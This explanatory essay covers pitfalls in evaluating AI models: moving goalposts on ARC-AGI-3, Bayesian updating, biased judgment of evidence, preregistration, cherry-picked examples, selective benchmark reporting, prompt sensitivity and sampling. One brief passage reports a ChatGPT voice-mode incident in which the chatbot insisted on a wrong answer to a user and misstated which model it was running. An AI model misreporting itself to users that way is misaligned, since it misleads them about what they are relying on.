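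It also helps to say in advance what a success will not prove. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it announced that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra got one. The foundation is now planning ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports will test whether models can invent new ideas. Since it stated the limits of ARC-AGI-3 at launch, nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its mind about AGI because a model did well.

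*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks in the series as hard for AI systems but easy for humans. If designers choose each new benchmark because current models fail at it, models will fail the newest one for as long as designers can find such tasks. These failures can identify useful problems to work on, but they are not evidence that models have stopped improving.

Before the launch, ARC Prize also predicted that even when models solved a game, they would need more actions than people. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize could report clearly that its prediction was wrong because "more actions than people" has a definite meaning.

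Broader predictions are harder to score. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called Astra impressive but said its success was not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) named robustness as the key question and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". After the November releases, the research group Epoch AI tried leading models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the group's standard for an employee. This fits Marcus's prediction, but almost any system has some problems with open-ended work. The prediction would have been more useful if he had listed specific tasks and a success rate that would have proved him wrong.

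Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, comes closer to this by defining AGI before giving a verdict. Mollick defines it as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, excluding physical work and dealing with people, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. A reader who wants a stricter definition can reject the label without disputing anything Mollick observed.

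Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, by changing the test after a bad score. OpenAI changed the test in July, but defensibly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, read through the model's attempts. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped its oldest moves as the history grew. Like the researchers who suspected BERT of using shortcuts, they tested their objection. They changed both settings, ran the games again and published both scores.

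ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out developer-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September it has reported both kinds of score with separate labels. This is usually the best way to revise a standard, because the old result stays on record and the new standard gets its own name. One imbalance remains. OpenAI looked for faults in the harness after a disappointing score, but evaluators rarely search that hard when a test confirms what they believed.

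### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. A belief of 0.8 is the same as odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

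If a capable model would fail a hard planning test 30% of the time and an incapable one would fail it 90% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third. An enthusiast who starts out 80% confident that the model is capable has odds of 4, which a failure cuts to 1.33, or about 57% confidence. A skeptic who starts at 20% goes from odds of 0.25 to 0.083, or about 8% confidence.

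| | Enthusiast | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one failure | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| After four independent failures | 0.047 | 0.003 |

After four failures, the likelihood ratio is (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, so both people should give the claim a probability below 0.05. Their estimates started far apart but are now close.

Now suppose the enthusiast sees the first failure, blames the prompt, and decides that even a capable model would have failed 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.8/0.9, and belief falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. If the enthusiast makes the same excuse after every failure, four failures lower belief to 0.71, and it would take 37 to lower it below 0.05.

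The prompt may have been bad, but the excuse also changes what a success would have meant. If a capable model fails 80% of the time, it passes 20% of the time, compared with 10% for an incapable model, so a pass would only double the odds that the model is capable. Under the original numbers, a pass would have multiplied those odds by seven. An enthusiast who would have welcomed a pass as strong evidence can't also call the test nearly worthless after a failure. Writing down both probabilities beforehand makes this inconsistency visible.

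The probabilities are guesses, but small errors in them don't change the result much. If the enthusiast had put the capable model's failure rate at 40% instead of 30%, the first failure would have lowered their confidence to 0.64 instead of 0.57.

A more serious worry is that the tests may not be independent. Four failures on tests that share a confusing answer format may have a single cause, and in the extreme case they count as one failure. The evaluator can count four results separately only if the tests would go wrong for different reasons.

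### Judging a study by its conclusion

People often do what the enthusiast did, without noticing. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that each method supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others.

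The students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. Because of the swap, differences in method can't explain this. By the end, supporters said they favored the death penalty more and opponents said they favored it less, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence. The students estimated their own change of attitude, so the experiment is stronger evidence that their ratings were biased than that their views actually moved further apart.

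Scientific training doesn't remove the bias. Jonathan Koehler, in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), studied science graduate students and then practicing scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. A reviewer of an AI benchmark is therefore less likely to be swayed by prior beliefs when asking "Could the model have seen these items in training?" than when asking "Is this a good benchmark?"

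Koehler argued that some of this may be defensible. If a thermometer in an ordinary office reads 60 degrees Celsius, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Likewise, a result that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be a mistake. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this much, but they objected to using evidence that had been judged in light of prior beliefs to strengthen those same beliefs. A skeptic may suspect a benchmark because a model they think is weak passed it, but they can't then count the benchmark's supposed flaws as new evidence that the model is weak, because that would count their prior belief twice.

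Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that the same evidence can rationally push two people's beliefs about a claim further apart. This can happen when they disagree about a fact, other than the claim itself, that affects how to read the result. If they agree on how probable the result is when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' rule requires them to update in the same direction.

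Suppose a critic publishes exactly one blunder by a model. A capable model would make the blunder in 1% of tries and an incapable one in half of them. The enthusiast believes that the critic made 100 tries. An incapable model would almost certainly have blundered many times in 100 tries, so the enthusiast takes the single blunder as strong evidence that the model is capable. The skeptic believes that the critic made only two tries. A capable model would blunder exactly once in two tries about 2% of the time, and an incapable one 50% of the time, so the skeptic becomes more confident that the model is incapable. Both reasoned correctly from their beliefs about how many tries the critic made.

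Disagreement that grows after new evidence is therefore not proof of bias, and the death penalty experiment doesn't settle whether its participants were irrational. But this defense only covers beliefs people held before they saw the evidence. An enthusiast who reads about the blunder and only then decides that the critic must have searched for weeks is making an excuse. Asking the critic how many tries there were would help, because once the two know the answer, their views should shift in the same direction.

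An evaluator working alone can use an exercise that Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They repeated the death penalty experiment and told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which made little difference. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, which largely removed the bias. Someone about to blame a prompt for a model's failure can ask whether they would have complained about the prompt if the model had passed.

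### A short preregistration form

A preregistration form for the hospital rotas could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model produces a valid rota in at least 90% of tries |
| Model and date | Exact name and version; date of the test |
| Setup | Full prompt; may run code; one try per rota; default effort setting |
| Tasks | The next 20 weekly rotas for the ward |
| Success | Every shift covered and no rule broken, according to a checking program |
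| Decision rule | Pass if at least 16 of the 20 rotas are valid |
| Belief beforehand | Enthusiast 0.80; skeptic 0.20 |
| Belief after a pass | Enthusiast 0.99; skeptic 0.82 |
| Belief after a failure | Enthusiast 0.15; skeptic 0.01 |
| Reasons to discard a try | Only a software crash before the model answers |

The manager can work out the later beliefs from the decision rule. A model that produces valid rotas 90% of the time would get at least 16 out of 20 about 96% of the time, while one that produces them 60% of the time would do so only 5% of the time. If the manager treats 90% as typical of a model that is good enough and 60% as typical of one that isn't, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is good enough by about 19, and a failure divides them by about 22. These figures hold only if the prompt and the checking program are sound. Anyone who doubts that should say so on the form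 and choose less extreme numbers.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that such forms matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, and 17 of the 30 trials published reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, 2 did. Treatments and trial designs also changed over those years, so the whole drop can't be attributed to registration.

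A form works only if people follow it or admit that they didn't. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered psychology studies against their plans. Only two followed their plans completely, and many of the others did not disclose all their deviations. An evaluator can also run a test privately and fill in the form afterwards, which is hard to detect when anyone can use the model in seconds.

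Some deviations from the plan are worth making. OpenAI's staff found the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness by reading the failed attempts, and a form that banned any change of plan would have kept them from acting on it. A better rule is to report the planned result first, then present anything found on closer inspection as a new claim and test it on new tasks.

Preregistration also can't fix a bad test. A skeptic could fill in every line of the form honestly and still choose 20 rotas of a kind the model is known to get wrong.

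## Choosing test examples

A hospital manager who tests a model's nurse scheduling only on weeks when half the nurses want leave will make it look worse than it is, and one who picks only quiet weeks will make it look better. Critics who publish a page of a model's blunders and developers who publish a page of its best work are selecting examples in the same way.

### What ten examples are worth

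Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Someone who asks it 200 questions will get about 20 wrong answers and can publish the ten silliest. A model that is right only 5% of the time will give about 10 right answers to 200 questions, and someone can publish those. A reader who saw only those examples would probably think the worse model was better.

The likelihood ratio shows how little evidence such a page provides. Assume that the person asking the questions publishes ten examples whenever they find at least ten. The table compares the model that is right 90% of the time with a worse one that is right 50% of the time in the first two rows and 5% in the last two.

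| Published evidence | Probability with the better model | Probability with the worse model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten failures picked from 200 questions | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 1.004 |
| Ten failures in the only ten questions | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,024 | About 10 million |
| Ten successes picked from 400 questions | Almost 100% | 99.6% | 1.004 |
| Ten successes in the only ten questions | 35% | 1 in 10 trillion | Over 3 trillion |

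Ten failures can be overwhelming evidence that a model is weak, or almost no evidence, depending on how many questions the critic asked. Successes are a little harder to collect from a very weak model. A model that is right 5% of the time has only a 55% chance of at least ten successes in 200 questions, so a strong model, which is almost certain to reach ten, is about 1.8 times as likely to do so. But it is easy to ask a chatbot another 200 questions, and then even the weak model is almost certain to reach ten.

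### Galleries of failures

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave examples meant to show that OpenAI's GPT-3 did not understand the world. In one, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 continues the story with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In another, GPT-3's solution for getting a wide dining table through a doorway is to saw the door in half.

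Marcus and Davis also published every test they had run, which few critics or developers do. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers that were nearly right or barely possible. They were right to call these counts "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of how many they dropped.

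Marcus and Davis ran most prompts at two settings, so the full list includes a second answer to each of the prompts above. In these answers, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass, and the diners have to take the table apart. Marcus and Davis marked both as successes. An enthusiast could have quoted them to give the opposite impression of the same model on the same prompts.

Later models did much better on the published failures. In 2022 the blog post *My Bet*, from Astral Codex Ten, reran some of them on a newer version of GPT-3. It solved five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, and scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 got all 15 right. Commenters suspected that the model had seen the prompts in training.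 Astral Codex Ten had checked for this by trying a similar example with each prompt, and one commenter reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4, and it did just as well.

The retests also had a selection problem, because they covered only prompts the original GPT-3 had failed. It would have got some of them right on a second run, so part of the newer version's improvement may be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-4's result, since a model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all 15 right only about once in 33,000 attempts. Rerunning all 157 tests on the old and new models would have measured progress more fairly.

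Marcus accepted that the models had improved. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes him offering to bet that he and Davis could still find "lots of examples" of failure within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Winning that bet would have proved little, because even a model that is right 99% of the time will fail about ten of every 1,000 questions. The retests show that these failures were poor evidence of a lasting limit, though, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledged, they don't refute Marcus's broader claim that the models lack genuine comprehension.

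### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Many language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", and the example became widely known because a child could get it right. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, explain that models process tokens instead of letters, so "strawberry" reaches the model as "str", "raw" and "berry". They also asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 randomly selected English words to measure how common the mistake was. It was right for 6,602 of them, or 85%.

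That is a high failure rate for such a simple task, but someone who had seen only "strawberry" might have guessed that GPT-4o was nearly always wrong. The example also drew attention to counting letters, although the models tested in *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) were much worse at locating them. *CharBench* tested seven models on strings of four to ten characters sampled from a large collection of text. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. An evaluator who relied on "strawberry" could therefore have underrated the models at counting letters and overrated them at locating letters.

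By November 2025, leading models could correctly count the r's in "strawberry." *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that they could still make mistakes with misspelled and made-up words, and presented signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question. If they did, a correct answer to it is now weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. The new failures can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they were selected from several deliberate attempts to fool the models.

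### Galleries of successes

The best-known collection of successes is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4. They relied mainly on striking examples, such as a unicorn that GPT-4 drew by writing code and a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. They preferred new and unusual tasks partly because GPT-4 might have seen the standard benchmarks in training. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation.

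GPT-4's unicorn drawing shows that it could turn an odd request into a recognizable picture, but not how often such requests succeed. The same paper has better evidence on arithmetic. Bubeck and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 random sums of the form 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, using numbers from 0 to 9, and it answered 58% correctly when it had to reply at once. They also reported other weaknesses. In *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, Marcus dismissed the idea that GPT-4 had much to do with AGI, but noted that Bubeck and colleagues had acknowledged its trouble with complex planning.

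Outsiders could try GPT-4 once OpenAI released it, but they could not try Google's LaMDA chatbot when a company executive published impressive conversations with it. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes two requests to Google for unedited output, neither of which got a reply. The author suspected special training and heavy editing but had no direct evidence of either. If only a model's developer can use it, the public is likely to see mostly successes, whereas users of a publicly available model will soon publish many of its failures. Differences between the published examples may therefore reflect who had access more than how the models differ.

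The same problem affects claims about AI in mathematics, even though the successes are now far more important. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems its model had failed to solve. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complained more generally that "successes are announced and failures are not". Failures can be far more common than readers of the news would expect. In January 2026 the success rate was 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

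Models have improved a lot since then. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the release as a shock to even the most adamant skeptic. Within two days OpenAI had withdrawn some of the papers, according to a Retraction Watch headline cited in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The release is strong evidence that AI can solve many open problems. To estimate how often it succeeds, a reader would also need to know how many problems the model attempted and how many of its solutions are correct.

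### Which benchmarks developers report

A benchmark score summarizes hundreds or thousands of items, so it is much harder to distort than a page of examples. But developers can choose which benchmarks to report, how to run them and which rivals to include. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes two cases from 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a test of academic knowledge when it reasoned step by step, and listed this beside the scores of other models that had not reasoned step by step. Under the other models' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.

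Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. A newer version of GPT-4 beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could compare the two. Chan still found Opus slightly better in use, so a flattering comparison can still lead to a correct conclusion.

Scores published under one model's name sometimes come from several different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as admitting that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

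It is less clear how much selective reporting distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from ten they had not. If developers had been inflating their scores or reporting them strategically, models should have looked better on the first set, but the study found no statistically significant evidence of this. This offers some reassurance about the field as a whole, but the study counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it. It could therefore easily miss a developer that left out a benchmark only when its latest model did badly.

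Readers can guard against selective reporting by giving more weight to benchmarks that rival developers also report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audited only benchmarks that appeared in the release reports of at least two of five developers. This rule excludes benchmarks that only one developer reports, but it also misses any that every developer chooses to omit.

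On tests of dangerous abilities, a low score can make a model look good. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of how developers report tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers preregister which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk.

### Items chosen because a model fails them

Researchers sometimes make a benchmark harder by discarding items that current models get right, a method called adversarial filtering. For HellaSwag, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, Rowan Zellers and colleagues kept replacing the wrong answers until they were hard for models to tell from the right one. People scored above 95% and the best models of the time below 48%, but four years later GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

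Filtering out questions that models get right is useful because a test that every model passes can't show which is best. But a filtered test no longer measures success at ordinary tasks, and it has a larger share of questions with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, and that a model gives the true answer 90% of the time. It will fail about 98 of the 980 sound questions, and at least 18 of its answers to the faulty questions will be marked wrong because they are right. If researchers keep only the questions marked wrong, the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 16%.

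Researchers can manage these problems by saying how they chose the items. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) tested letter counting on 10,000 words and stated that each had at least three of the target letter and at least one double letter, a combination meant to make errors more likely. Readers of that description should not confuse a score on those words with the 85% that GPT-4o achieved on randomly selected ones. Researchers can also disclose that they did not filter the items. Epoch AI says it does not select the unsolved problems in *FrontierMath* "to be difficult for AI per se".

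### When one example is enough

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's results in research mathematics "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. This holds no matter how many attempts failed, but each success has to be genuine. A proof that passes Lean, a program that checks every logical step, is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, while a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. The developer also has to disclose how much people helped and whether the solution, or most of it, had already been published.

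A single failure can reveal a danger. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose once in 10,000 questions, its accuracy on those questions is 99.99%, but at a million questions a day it would make that mistake about 100 times a day. A critic can report such a failure without showing that it is typical, but needs to show that it could cause serious harm, that real users or attackers might plausibly trigger it, and that others can reproduce it with the same model and input.

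It can be hard to tell which model produced an answer. In September 2026, a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" contains three e's, even after spelling the word out. The chatbot had said it was running GPT-6. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, Landymore (2026) reported an OpenAI employee's reply that voice mode used an older model, which could pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so. The video was therefore poor evidence about GPT-6. It was better evidence of a flaw in the product, because users could receive a weaker model's answers while believing they came from the newest one.

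### Drawing a sample

To measure how often a model succeeds, an evaluator first has to decide which tasks the success rate should describe. The hospital manager might choose all 2,080 weekly rotas that the hospital's 40 wards needed last year. The manager then numbers them and has a computer pick 100 at random. Fixing the sample size beforehand matters because someone who checks the score after each rota can stop when the score suits them.

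Suppose that the model produces 83 valid rotas. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 83% plus or minus 7 points, or roughly 76% to 90%. Testing four times as many rotas would roughly halve the margin. The formula is unreliable when a model passes or fails almost everything. If the model made no mistakes in 100 rotas, the manager should still allow for a failure rate of up to about 3%.

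*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) reviewed more than 2,000 works on language models and found that only about a quarter of those claiming record results included statistical tests. De Wynter used GPT-4o to classify the papers, and its labels agreed with manual checks about 92% of the time.

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that worry the manager most, such as holiday weeks. The manager can test more of them and report the results separately. Suppose holiday weeks make up 10% of all rotas, and the model gets 45 of 50 ordinary rotas right but only 20 of 50 holiday ones. Pooling the two groups gives 65%, which is too low because holiday weeks make up half of the test. Weighting each group by how common it is gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. The 40% is still a reason not to rely on the model for holiday weeks.

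Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports models' failures as well as their successes in mathematics. Its companion paper, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because they leave out failed attempts. To count those too, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, picked 68 that were unsolved, important and apparently difficult. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

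Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI published these results but stated that they were not a benchmark score. Announcing only the five solutions would have been accurate and impressive, but it would not have told readers that Astra solved only 3% of the problems on its first attempt at $300 per problem. The 3% figure applies to September's models and to problems chosen for their difficulty. Because a solution required a proof in Lean, the figure may understate how often Astra found the right mathematical argument.

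## Choosing prompts, tools and computing budgets

A hospital manager who has drawn a fair sample of rotas still has to decide how to ask the model for them. The manager can write the rules as a paragraph or a list, include a finished rota as an example, let the model run code, and pay for more or less reasoning. These choices, which researchers call elicitation, can change the model's score as much as the choice of tasks.

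Suppose the manager has ten prompts that all ask for the same thing, and the model's share of valid rotas with each one is

42, 49, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 67, 71 and 78%

The hospital will adopt the model if it scores at least 60%. A skeptic tries the prompts in random order and stops at the first one that scores below 60%, because they expected that result. An enthusiast also tries them in random order, but blames each low score on the prompt and stops at the first one that reaches 60%. Within three prompts, the skeptic has an 83% chance of seeing a failure and the enthusiast has a 97% chance of seeing a pass. If both try all ten prompts and report the score that suits them, the skeptic reports 42% and the enthusiast reports 78%, while the mean of the ten scores is 60.6%.

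A skeptic who sees a prompt fail may honestly consider the test finished, while an enthusiast may just as honestly think the prompt needs more work. People can also choose prompts deliberately to get the result they want. *ProSA* (2024), a study of how models respond to different prompts, acknowledges that its findings could help someone produce a cherry-picked evaluation report.

### How much wording has mattered

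A model is prompt-sensitive if its measured performance changes when the wording or format of a request changes but the meaning does not. Some format changes also alter the task. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history test, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could score below 25% when they had to complete a text without options. Recalling a fact is harder than recognizing it, so that gap isn't necessarily due to prompt sensitivity.

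Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details of prompt formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The 76-point gap is atypical, but the true gaps were probably larger than the measured ones because the study tried so few formats per task.

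Prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, switching formats put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test accounts for chance in which questions an evaluator draws, but not for the choice of format.

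*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions, using about 6.5 million prompts in all. One task was to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the score of one version of Flan-T5 by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger version by 46. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model better than another.

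In the same study, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had to choose which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 8% can hardly measure how well the model knew rhymes. The model may have named another word, or answered in a form the scoring program did not accept.

### Sensitive models or rigid scoring

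*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of the reported sensitivity came from scoring. The researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. A common automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a written answer. The researchers compared this method with having a second model read the written answer and judge whether it matched the correct one.

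On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, Gemma-2's accuracy under the automatic method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

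Better scoring didn't remove all the sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also marked the answers to 300 questions from the six benchmarks, and 27% of the questions were marked right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. These differences can cancel out in an average, so they may matter less when comparing models than when asking a single question.

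A judge model isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested both newer and older models. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

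| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Stray quotation marks and blank lines barely affected the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but typos still hurt their performance. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote them and may have made the questions tidier. The researchers ran each test only once, so some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs. Picking the most damaging of several changes exaggerates that variation. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

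Other recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would attend to first, such as a watercolor or a dog left out in the rain. Across 262 reworded prompts, it found no statistically reliable shift in their choices. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models score the same recorded behavior against differently worded instructions. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less steady, and larger models in a family tended to be more sensitive to wording than smaller ones. Bad wording is a less plausible explanation for a new model's failure than it was for GPT-3's, but it is still worth checking.

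### Which score to report

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. With the ten rota prompts, it could be any of these:

| Claim | Figure to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who write their own prompts will get a valid rota most of the time | Mean | 60.6% |
| The wording hardly matters | Gap between worst and best | 36 points |
| A product with one built-in prompt will work well | Best prompt, retested on new rotas | 78% before retesting |
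| No ordinary wording will give poor results | Worst prompt, retested on new rotas | 42% before retesting |

The mean is a fair forecast only if managers are about equally likely to use each of the ten wordings. The worst of the ten also isn't the worst possible prompt, and a model can score very low with a bad one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best.

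Someone choosing a model for many different uses may want both a high peak and steady results. Mizrahi and colleagues combine them as

combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean))

For the rotas, this gives 0.78 × (1 − 0.174), or 0.64. A model that scored 70% with every prompt would get 0.70 and rank higher, even though its best score is lower.

The highest-scoring prompt needs retesting because some of its lead is luck. Suppose all ten prompts were equally good, with a true success rate of 60%, and the manager tried each on a different set of 50 rotas. The highest score would still be about 71% on average, and the lowest about 49%. On new rotas, both prompts would average 60%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking the chosen prompt on new samples for this reason. A skeptic's lowest-scoring prompt needs the same check.

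### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Researchers can answer some questions about a model by looking directly at the probabilities it assigns to text instead of prompting it. To find out whether it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, they can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They could also test this with a prompt that quotes the phrase and asks the model which word is more likely to come next.

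Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that asking a model a question about grammar is a harder test than reading the probabilities it assigns to text, because the model must both have learned the grammatical pattern and be able to report on it. They compared the two methods on six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, and reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results. They concluded that a wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

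Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that this advantage shrinks as models grow. It can even reverse, as Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found when it tested 17 models on where to put the stress in a sentence. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Using probabilities worked better for the small models, but asking which sentence was better worked far better for the larger Gemma 4 models.

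Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasize words without a reason, which makes the probabilities of emphasized sentences hard to interpret. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed word with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell both when Pasternak read the probabilities and when the model chose between two sentences, but it fell proportionally more when Pasternak read the probabilities.

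*FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions can also make their probabilities a worse guide to grammar. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found that, on general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", models' answers matched people's ratings better than the models' probabilities did. The unstable multiple-choice scores that Hua and colleagues reported came from reading probabilities. Neither answers nor probabilities give direct access to a model's competence, so it is best to use both. That isn't always possible, because many companies don't reveal the probabilities, and OpenAI withdrew access to some of them for one model.

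### The dispute over grammatical sentences

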